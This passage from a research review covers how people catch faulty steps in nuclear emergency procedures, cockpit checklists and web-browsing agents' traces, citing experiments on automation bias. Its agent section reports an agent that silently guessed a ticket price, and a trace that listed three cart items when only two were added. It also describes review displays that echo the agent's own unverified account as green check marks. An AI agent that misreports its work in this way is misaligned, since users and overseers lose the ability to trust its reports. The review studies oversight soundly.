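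Because NRC staff could not use the 1982 guidelines to judge flowcharts, they commissioned the work by Barnes and colleagues. The team searched the research literature, examined flowcharts from seven operating companies, and interviewed three firms that designed flowcharts and several people who examined operators for their licences. It found only a few studies of flowcharts as procedures for people to follow, and none of those it cites as evidence for flowcharts took place in a control room. One used instructions for dialling telephone calls, another taught people to make diagnoses from X-rays, and in a third, nurses diagnosed diseases more accurately with decision trees. The team drew its advice on layout from graphic design, map-making and psychology. Barnes and colleagues call their techniques hypotheses that still need testing.

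The NRC's guidance on computerised procedures comes from *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000). A later paper, *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*, found that some functions of these systems, and some of the problems people have using them, still lacked up-to-date guidance. In a 2022 research letter, the NRC acknowledges that much of its guidance on designing for human operators is based on experience at plants and on research in other fields, such as aviation and defence. Only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting. The recommendations may still be good, but a designer can't assume that one such as "use a flowchart for decisions" is a finding about reactor operators.

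### Crews that caught their own slips

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined whether operators need to do more than follow the steps in their emergency procedures. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants worked through two emergencies on training simulators, giving 38 cases. The researchers chose emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover, and studied videotapes of what the crews said and did. Every crew used two-column procedures, so the study does not compare formats, but it does show when people depart from a plan they are supposed to follow.

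In one kind of emergency, an early step was to check whether the emergency water injection had started. It had not, so the crews should have moved to the right-hand column and from there to a different procedure. Three of the 20 crews continued down the left-hand column. Two steps later they had to confirm certain valves had closed, which happens automatically when the injection starts. All three crews knew it had not started, realised they must be in the wrong place, and went back.

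A flowchart might have prevented this slip by making operators choose between two arrows. But the crews recovered because they understood the state of the plant and saw that the next action made no sense. The procedure was correct, so these three cases provide little evidence about whether people can find errors in one.

Another crew did find an error. In a two-column procedure, the left-hand column normally describes a healthy plant, but the author of one step had put a sign of trouble there:

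| Expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| High radiation from any steam line monitor | Go to the procedure for a ruptured tube |

Radiation was normal, so the format's rules required the crew to start responding to a ruptured tube, even though no tube had ruptured. The operator reading the procedure noticed that a correct answer would lead to the wrong procedure, and the shift supervisor agreed to skip the instruction. The plant later corrected the step. The format was partly responsible for this mistake, because an author drawing a flowchart would have had to label the arrow to the tube procedure "yes" or "no" and might have noticed the reversal.

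### When crews rejected a step

The best evidence on questioning a procedure comes from a scenario in which crews lost and then restored the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The crews then returned to an earlier procedure, which included a step to close the valves they had opened to restore the water. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. Having just opened the valves themselves, they could easily see what closing them would do.

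Another step called for emergency injection if the pressure had fallen below 1,830 pounds per square inch. The pressure was lower than this for all seven crews that reached the step, and all seven decided against injection. For five crews this was a good decision. The pressure had dropped only because of the cooling they had started, so injection was unnecessary and could have cut off the water supply again. In the other two cases, injection was needed because a relief valve was also leaking.

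The crews rejected the step in all five cases where it was unsuitable, but also in both cases where it was right. In one of those two cases, only one person was really being tested, since the rest of the crew knew the scenario. As far as seven cases can show, the crews were very willing to overrule this step but could not tell when they should. Roth and colleagues present the episode as a sign of how much crews rely on their own understanding, but it equally shows that people who question a plan can be wrong.

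Before overruling the procedure, some crews looked for signs that would have contradicted their explanation. One crew checked the radiation monitors, the pressure in the containment building and the water level in the reactor. They also asked one another for objections. Such checks are a better safeguard than general scepticism because they can show that a suspicious-looking step is correct.

### When crews waited for an instruction

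Crews at the other plant faced a version in which they never got the water supply back. As at Three Mile Island, a relief valve was letting steam out of the pressuriser while the water level in it rose. The procedure for the lost water supply did not help the crews find the leak. Three of the eight crews never identified it. Of the five that did, four closed a second valve to stop it. Roth and colleagues estimate that about 10% of crews had difficulty across their scenarios, which understates how hard this one was.

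A caution in the procedure allowed crews to start the emergency injection themselves "if conditions degrade". Conditions got worse, and six of the eight crews discussed injection or a more drastic measure that includes it. Five decided against it, four of them because they could find no instruction to do it. In the debriefing, six crews said they had thought they must wait for a reading to reach a stated limit. None had mentioned the caution while discussing what to do, and only four had read it aloud.

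Waiting was not clearly a mistake, because injection would have replaced the lost water but might have delayed the recovery of the steam generators. But most crews looked for a rule instead of weighing these effects, although the procedure already allowed them to decide. Vague wording was probably part of the problem, since some crews at the other plant considered a much smaller change a degraded condition. Moving the caution into a coloured box would not clarify what "degrade" means.

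These crews also had good reason to take the procedures seriously. Operators in an emergency are under pressure and may misunderstand what is happening. According to Roth and colleagues, even the crews that failed to find the fault would eventually have reached instructions that prevented serious core damage. This protection is the main advantage of symptom-based procedures, and it limits what a crew can gain by departing from them. Someone who approves an automated plan may have no such protection if the plan is wrong.

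### A procedure that crews could not reach

In another scenario, water from the reactor leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and from there into a third system. The plant had a procedure for the first leak, and one step directed crews to it if they found radiation in a neighbouring building. In the simulation, radiation usually appeared there only after the crew had passed that step, and the rules gave them no reason to go back. Some crews followed a route that bypassed the step. Only one of the nine crews reached the procedure in the prescribed way.

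Barnes and colleagues associate this timing problem with flowcharts, but it occurred in a two-column text. It can happen in any format that has people check a condition once and move on. A reviewer reading the procedure might also miss it, because each step is reasonable and the trouble arises only when events happen in a particular order.

Two crews in this scenario also had trouble with a cycle between two procedures. For one of them it worked like this:

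```
Leak procedure:      pumps on  --> pressure rises --> go to stopping procedure
Stopping procedure:  pumps off --> pressure falls --> go to leak procedure
```

The leak was the right size to keep the crew looping between the two procedures indefinitely. During the second round, the crew's technical adviser recognised the loop and suggested leaving the pumps off so that the crew could get further through the leak procedure. An expert whom Roth and colleagues cite would have preferred to turn the pumps on and ignore the instruction to leave that procedure. The adviser had found the flaw in the plan but may not have chosen the best way round it. A single chart of both procedures would at least have shown arrows running in both directions between them, although whether a crew gets caught in the loop depends on the leak.

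Most crews made up for the missing guidance. All nine suspected that water was leaking through a set of valves into the low-pressure system, and seven isolated the affected part. Five had realised early that the leak was unusual, because they saw less humidity and radiation in the containment building than they expected. They noticed what was missing because they knew what should have been there, like a reviewer who spots a missing step in a plan.

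Some crews split up, with one group continuing through the procedure while the other looked for the leak. In the two scenarios with this kind of leak, these crews took an average of 33 minutes to reach the procedure for cooling the plant, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two tasks (p < 0.05). Splitting up may not explain the whole difference, because crews chose how to organise themselves and most of those that alternated were in the slower scenario. In the other scenario, the gap was only eight minutes. Splitting up is still sensible when following the plan and questioning it compete for attention.

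### When the computer reads the instruments

A computerised procedure could have solved the problem with the unreachable procedure by continuing to check for radiation after the crew had passed that step and alerting them when it appeared. Computerised procedures also spare operators from searching for readings and calculating how close the water is to boiling.

The display creates a new problem if its data are wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the water seem cooler than it is. The screen shows "22 °C" and "MET", and an operator who trusts it starts the pumps when the water is nearly boiling. An operator using paper procedures might read the same faulty instrument and make the same mistake, but at the control panel they would also see the instruments around it, and one of those may give a reading inconsistent with the faulty one.

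The scenario with the unreachable procedure shows how this can help. The researchers had suppressed the alarm that would normally reveal high pressure in the low-pressure cooling system. Seven of the nine crews still found the problem early, after noticing water collecting in a tank and checking each place it could have come from. A crew that missed this clue discovered the problem by chance, when an operator went to stop a pump and saw that a nearby pressure reading had not fallen as expected. A screen that showed only the readings for the current step would have made that discovery less likely.

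Even when its data are correct, a computer can also apply a rule too literally. At one step in the same scenario, crews had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was stable or rising, because a fall might indicate a break. The pressure was falling for six crews, but four of them treated it as stable because they knew their own cooling was bringing it down. A program would have marked the condition "NOT MET". The crew could overrule the program, but the pilots who saw a harmless wet runway marked in red found the warning hard to ignore even when they disagreed with it.

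None of these operators used a computerised procedure, so the study cannot show how often crews would accept a false reading or a misleading mark. An experiment could measure this by giving crews the same emergencies on paper and on a screen. Some of the emergencies would include wrong readings, and others would include odd but correct readings to measure false alarms.

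## Paper and electronic checklists in the cockpit

In the early 1990s, NASA ran a small experiment with airline crews that compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. The pilots had to notice when the step in front of them was wrong for the aircraft, much as a plan reviewer would, although they had no plan to approve. Most other research on cockpit checklists is less like plan review because it tests whether pilots skip steps in a correct list.

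### Lists for routine flights and for emergencies

Normal checklists cover routine stages of every flight, such as the minutes before takeoff. Non-normal checklists, which crews keep in an emergency handbook, deal with failures such as a loss of hydraulic pressure and events such as landing on water.

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) explains that at most airlines, pilots do key steps from memory and then confirm them with a normal checklist, a method known as "do and verify". In an emergency, pilots mostly "read and do", carrying out each step as they read it, because they have not memorised the procedure. The exceptions are a few urgent "memory items", which they do at once and confirm on the list afterwards.

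Unlike "read and do", the "do and verify" method gives pilots a second chance to catch a mistake. Pilots who skip a line when using "read and do" may never take that action, and if a line does not suit the situation, they may do something harmful. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that an emergency checklist also has to work for readers who may be distracted, tired, overloaded and anxious.

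### How an electronic checklist prevents skipped steps

Pilots often keep their place on a paper checklist with a thumb. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), says that when pilots can't do an item yet or are distracted, the thumb moves on and they may forget the item.

Boorman describes two accidents that began with a skipped check. In 1996, the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the checklist item for the hydraulic pumps. The flaps and landing gear did not extend normally, and the captain landed with the wheels up. Everyone got out safely. In 1987, an MD-80 crew in Detroit skipped the whole taxi checklist, which included setting the flaps. The takeoff warning system also failed to alert them. The aircraft crashed on takeoff, killing 156 people.

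On the Boeing 777's electronic checklist, a box marks the next unfinished item, and "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appears only when every item is done. The screen always shows the next normal checklist in sequence, so the Detroit crew would have seen the taxi list when they tried to start the one after it. If a step has to wait until landing, the system adds it to the landing checklist.

The 777 also senses whether pilots have completed certain items. Here is how two items before landing might work:

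| Item | Paper | Electronic, without sensing | Electronic, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing gear down | Pilot checks the gear and moves a thumb to the next line | Pilot checks the gear and ticks the item | Item turns green when sensors report that the gear is down |
| Briefing completed | Pilot answers and moves on | Pilot ticks the item | Pilot ticks the item, because there is nothing to sense |

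An electronic checklist can keep the pilot's place, sense which items are complete, or do both. If it only keeps the pilot's place, the pilot still has to look at the landing gear, but if it senses completed items, the pilot can finish the list without looking.

### How many accidents the 777's checklist might have prevented

To estimate the benefit of electronic checklists, Boorman and a colleague at Boeing analysed 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001 in which checklist errors might have played a part. For each accident, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that, if so, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, then multiplied the two. An accident with a 50% chance of a checklist error and an 80% chance of prevention would count as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

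| Type of electronic checklist | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Keeps the pilot's place but has no connection to the aircraft | 8.3 |
| Also senses some items and selects the right emergency list, as on the 777 | 15.2 |
| Also alerts pilots before takeoff or landing if a checklist is incomplete | 19.5 |

These figures are judgments rather than counts of errors, and Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts who made them were not unbiased. One was an instructor and the other a designer, and both had worked on the 777's checklist. Only the 777 version existed at the time. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) presents the last figure as a finding that 19 accidents could have been prevented, but that number is a sum of guesses about a hypothetical system.

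The method also could not show that electronic checklists were worse, because it examined only whether a different checklist would have prevented past accidents. It left out any new accidents that an electronic checklist might cause.

Myers also cites a Boeing simulator study in which pilots made 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. This is more direct evidence, but Boeing did not publish the study, so outsiders cannot judge what it counted as an error or how much the result depended on the scenarios. In another experiment Myers describes, 20 Boeing 747 crew members looked up information and solved performance calculations. They gave about 1.3 times as many correct answers with electronic media as with paper and worked twice as fast, but these tasks did not test whether crews skip checklist steps.

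It is still very plausible that electronic checklists reduce skipped items, because they make it obvious when a pilot misses a line. That is a separate question from whether they help pilots notice that a line is wrong.

### The engine shutdown experiment

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulator experiment in which 12 airline crews flew a trip of four short flights. The experiment compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. The "manual-sensed" version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the "automatic-sensed" version marked completed items without waiting for the crew.

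*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports on an engine shutdown in what was probably the same simulation. It compares a paper checklist with two electronic ones, and performing the steps from memory with reading them from the list. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) says that the automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other instruments contradicted it. It reports that 75% of crews followed this advice, and that 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) gives the same percentages for an experiment it does not name, but says only that the crews shut down "an engine".

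Researchers often cite this result as evidence of automation bias, but the groups must have been tiny. If the 12 crews were divided equally among the three checklists, each group had four, and the difference was three crews against one. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.49, so it could easily be due to chance. The later accounts also give no figure for the manual-sensed list, which could have shown whether making crews acknowledge each item protects them.

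Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a procedure becomes more automatic. This can happen when crews work from memory, or when they rely on the checklist's display of the aircraft's state without looking at the instruments. Either way, they may act before comparing the possible explanations. In the route-planning experiment, by contrast, a ready-made proposal did not clearly reduce the number of displays that pilots opened.

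The checklists differed in more than format, because the automatic one also assessed the aircraft's state. A designer can stop pilots skipping lines without accepting the risk of a wrong assessment. Boorman estimated that more than half of the 777 checklist's benefit came from functions that need no connection to the aircraft. Even with sensing, pilots can check an item themselves and then say it aloud, and Myers quotes 1996 FAA guidance that this may be necessary for some items.

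### Telling people to verify

Experiments with computer alerts give stronger evidence that people act on a false cue. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a screen falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

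Skitka's *Automation* reports a larger experiment, in which 80 students steered a symbol towards a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the symbol passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

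| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Like the computer marks on mammograms, the aid improved performance on some events and worsened it on others. The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

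Skitka then tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. This reminder, a second crew member, and training in which the experimenters said that students must verify every instruction all made no significant difference to how many wrong instructions students followed. Students followed fewer after training that explained the two typical mistakes, which are missing what the aid misses and obeying it when it is wrong. They followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

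The "Verify" result comes from one of the few direct tests of a small display change, and it suggests that adding "please check this" to an automated plan would achieve little. But the students were busy steering, and someone with no task besides reading the plan might respond better to the reminder.

Some designers want to automate more of the work. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues compared a checklist like the Boeing 787's with one that carries out steps itself. Their experiment, with 12 pilots, did not examine automation bias, so it does not show whether pilots would notice the system taking a wrong step.

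### A checklist that Flight 1549 could not finish

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The pilots landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010) lists the design of emergency checklists among the safety issues in the accident.

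The first officer used the paper checklist for the failure of both engines. The NTSB found that this was the most suitable checklist in the handbook, although it did not fully apply. It was designed for a failure at high altitude, where a crew has time to restart an engine. The pilots completed only nine of the 15 steps in the first of its three parts and none in the other two, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*.

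The crew lost time because of the checklist's assumptions. Both pilots realised they were too slow for the best chance of a restart and too low to gain speed by diving, but the first officer still spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. These attempts could not have worked, because the engines were still burning fuel and the problem was physical damage. The NTSB notes that the pilots could have moved on to other critical tasks if they had known this, but it thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose such complex engine problems.

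The length and order of the list made this worse. A crew with only a few minutes may never read the steps near the end of a long list, however important they are. A shorter or reordered list could have let the crew get to the most useful actions in time.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a separate checklist for the failure of both engines at low altitude. It also called for guidelines on the length of emergency checklists and the order of critical items, such as starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The guidelines would cover "gates" too, which let a crew leave a list that does not suit the situation. A gate might look like this:

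```
1. High enough to restart an engine? --no--> Go to step 12 (prepare to land)
      |
     yes
      v
2. Begin the restart
```

A gate works only if pilots can answer its question. The crew of Flight 1549 knew they were low, so this gate could have sent them to the right steps. The question "Can the engines restart?" would not have helped them, because they did not know how badly the engines were damaged.

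Nobody can tell from one accident how much a better checklist would have helped. The NTSB judged that the crew would have been more likely to complete a checklist written for low altitude. This seems right, because such a checklist could leave out most of the restart steps. To find the problem with the original checklist in advance, a reviewer would have had to ask at what altitude a crew might need it.

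### What the design guidance rests on

NASA's research on checklist design began after the NTSB asked for better ways to present checklists and for standards on their typography, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023). In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener examined the format, length and use of normal checklists in a field study. The study covered 42 crews, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991). NASA's researchers found that social pressures and poor physical design led pilots to misuse checklists or not use them. Such observations can show where pilots have trouble, but not how much a shorter list or larger print would reduce errors.

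The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006) came with a tool for auditing a checklist. Parts of the guidance went out of date when European regulations changed, and the authority withdrew it in November 2026.

The experiments behind particular rules often bear little resemblance to work in a cockpit. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Feldman, Barshi and colleagues, 2017), a NASA guide to the literature, includes a test in which people recognised single words slightly faster in a font without serifs. That result is a reasonable basis for choosing a font, but it is weak evidence about whether a pilot under stress will skip a line.

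Evidence on memory items, the steps pilots must perform from memory in an emergency, is more relevant. *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals* (2023), a brief from the aviation safety company PRISM, says that airlines have been reducing the number of these items and typically require only one to three per emergency. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au gave 16 Boeing 737 pilots tabletop exercises without revealing the purpose of the test. Some identified the failure wrongly, chose the wrong checklist or made mistakes in the steps. The experiment had no group that read the steps instead, so it does not show how many of these errors a written list would have prevented. Even a written list may not help a pilot who has misidentified the failure, because that pilot may well choose the wrong list.

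Feldman and colleagues describe the experiment closest to plan review, in which Barshi and Healy had people proofread sets of multiplication problems for errors, to imitate a routine checklist. One group saw the operations in the same order in every set, a second saw them in varying orders, and a third received alerts designed to interrupt the routine. The second and third groups found significantly more errors than the first.

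Pilots can't shuffle most checklists, because the order of the actions matters. A company could more easily shuffle the questions it asks people who review automated plans, but shuffling them conflicts with the advice from software inspections to put the most important questions first. The company could compromise by keeping the question about the most dangerous error at the top and shuffling the rest.

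## Reviewing the record of a web-browsing agent

A web-browsing agent is a program that opens websites, clicks, types and reads pages to carry out a request. The user may not look at it again until the work is done. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its steps, reasons and evidence, which the user can check before relying on the result.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how the display of this trace affects what people notice, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second and third studies, participants reviewed finished work rather than approving actions in advance. They had more information than someone approving a plan, because they could see what the agent had found.

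### A ticket price that the agent guessed

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent whose ordinary trace lists its plan, each action with a short explanation, and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots beside the text. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Its results therefore measure what the person and the agent achieved together, not how often participants detected errors.

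One task concerned a family with two adults and children aged five and two. Participants asked how much the family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

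Some invented prices show why this is easy to miss. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for each of the two adults and $30 for the older child, the younger child gets in free, and the passes cost $300. Day tickets for four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes save $140. If the agent guesses that the older child's ticket costs $20, the total becomes $400 and the saving $100. The arithmetic is correct, $100 is believable, and the only sign of the error is a remark about an estimate somewhere in a long trace.

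The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Day ticket prices also varied by day, and one participant wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and a third only weekend prices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so strict marking does not explain the ten failures.

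Someone who approved the agent's plan in advance could not have caught the guess. A step such as "look up the ticket prices" is sound, and the error arose only when the agent failed to find one of the prices and guessed it.

A trace can also be wrong about what happened. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. This was the only failure in nine attempts at that task.

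Participants noticed some of the errors they let through. One saw that the agent had not used the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another knew that a list of recipes was missing one of six but thought five were probably enough.

### Three summaries of finished work

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. Here is how each might present the faulty aquarium answer, with the same invented prices. The first is a flowchart of the main steps:

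```
[Find day-ticket prices]
           ↓
[Find the price of annual passes]
           ↓
[Work out the cost of four visits]
           ↓
[Subtract: the family saves $100]
```

The second is a cited summary, in which the reader can click on certain phrases (here in italics) to see a screenshot:

> The family would save $100. The agent found prices on *the aquarium's website*, worked out *the cost of four visits* and subtracted *the price of the passes*.

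The third is a specification, which lists what a correct answer requires and what the agent assumed:

> **Requirements**
> ☑ Day-ticket prices for two adults and two children
> ☑ Price of annual passes for the same family
> ☑ Cost of four visits
>
> **Assumptions**
> • A youth ticket costs half as much as an adult ticket
> • The family does not live in Washington State

A designer can write the requirements before the agent starts, but the agent makes its assumptions as it works. Because the specification includes these assumptions, it also differs in content from this flowchart, which doesn't show that the agent guessed a price.

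Each of the 12 participants used all three displays, reviewing two wrong answers and one right answer with each. They thought aloud as they worked and could always open the ordinary trace. Eight had taken part in the first study.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
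| Average time on right answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

The accuracy figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Participants could also answer that there was not enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks. People who used the specification accepted the right answer all 12 times, so they were not simply rejecting more answers of every kind.

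But each display had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may just have been easier to find. With only two wrong answers per display, one obvious error could have produced much of the gap. The researchers call the comparison exploratory.

Participants also took longer with the specification, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for each of the other formats. These times include talking and typing, but the extra time may have helped people find errors regardless of format. Participants also consulted the ordinary trace more often when they had the specification, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. The specification was supposed to replace that long trace, but the trace may have helped them find some of the errors.

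Participants had a similar view of that record. They liked the ordinary trace least, giving it an average rank of 3.00. But the eight who also ranked the displays for checking gave it the best average rank, 2.00.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained their decision by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But a reader can agree with every box without checking whether the agent carried out the steps correctly. The box "Find day-ticket prices", for example, looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up.

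Showing evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open every screenshot when several supported the same point.

An overview of the process can still help reviewers. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent's steps never included checking whether the writer of a review had a child. Several people found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. A flowchart may help a reviewer notice that the agent skipped a step, but it may also hide that the agent did a step badly.

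Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested persuasion on more people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different with the answers. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how well each group could tell right answers from wrong ones.

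| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The AI's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments improved their judgment. People who saw the arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference from people shown nothing was about seven judgments in a hundred, which could easily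 be chance.

Comparing responses within the group that saw the trace gives better evidence of persuasion. When people said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning may not have caused the less accurate judgments, though, because people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to call its explanation helpful.

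### A specification linked to the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the ordinary trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the steps and screenshots behind it and highlighted the relevant words. The display also had a short summary with citations, which most people ignored, and links to the websites the agent had visited.

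Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the second study. Participants could use the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

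| | Ordinary trace | Linked specification | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
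| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The small gain in accuracy with the linked specification came entirely from avoiding two false alarms that occurred with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so a study of this size could have missed an important difference in either direction. Many participants also repeated the agent's task themselves, which may have narrowed any difference. Several said they would not do so for everyday tasks, and the display might matter more to someone who relies on it alone.

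People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the linked specification, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. People who accepted a correct answer took almost the same time with either display (208 and 211 seconds).

The confidence results are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident on average than people who accepted a right one (3.64 compared with 5.05), so a company could have asked for a second review whenever confidence was low. With the linked specification, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so low confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

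However, the increase in misplaced confidence is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The calculation treats these as independent observations, although they came from the same 12 people. The researchers report nine intervals for accuracy, time and confidence. Only the interval for this increase excludes zero, and it barely does. The true effect could be very large or close to zero.

### Check marks that repeat the agent's mistake

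The linked specification put a symbol beside each requirement: a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. The researchers created these marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark.

In the aquarium example, the agent might guess the youth price and then record that it had found all the ticket prices. A program that fills in the specification from the trace would then put a green check mark beside "Day-ticket prices for two adults and two children". To the reviewer, it would look as if somebody had checked the answer, when the answer and the mark both come from the same mistake.

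Such a mark can be weak evidence that the agent met a requirement. Suppose an agent fails to meet a certain requirement in 10 tasks out of 100 and recognises two of these failures. A display that copies the agent's account gives the other 98 tasks a green check mark, and eight of those marks are false. The probability of a failure is therefore about 8% for tasks with a green mark, compared with 10% for all tasks. A separate program that compares the agent's work with the websites might catch eight of the ten failures without raising false alarms. Its green marks would look the same on the screen, but only two of the 92 would be false, so the probability would fall to about 2%.

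*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, calls this risk "substitution", meaning that the system that did the work also supplies the explanation and validation that justify it. The risk would remain if a second AI model filled in the marks but read only the first model's trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. They did not test this, and the links, highlights and lists could also have made people feel they had checked thoroughly. One participant distrusted the marks because they made the system look "100% confident". An experiment could test the effect of the marks by giving some reviewers the same specification without marks and others the specification with marks from an independent check.

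A study of programmers found high confidence in a similar situation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short pieces of code, which had to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Every task had the checks, so we cannot tell how much of this confidence came from seeing the code pass.

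Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not (p = 0.023). The sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed another also rated their checking higher on the task where they fixed it. A company deciding which approvals to review again might learn more by asking "How carefully did you check this?" than "How sure are you?", at least while employees have no reason to exaggerate.

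### Later tests of trace displays

Two later experiments found clearer benefits from redesigned traces, but on easier tasks. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent did, such as how it spent its time and which files it produced. They got 93% right with a new display and 80% with an existing one, and took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Both displays offered the same kinds of information, so the difference probably comes from how it was arranged.

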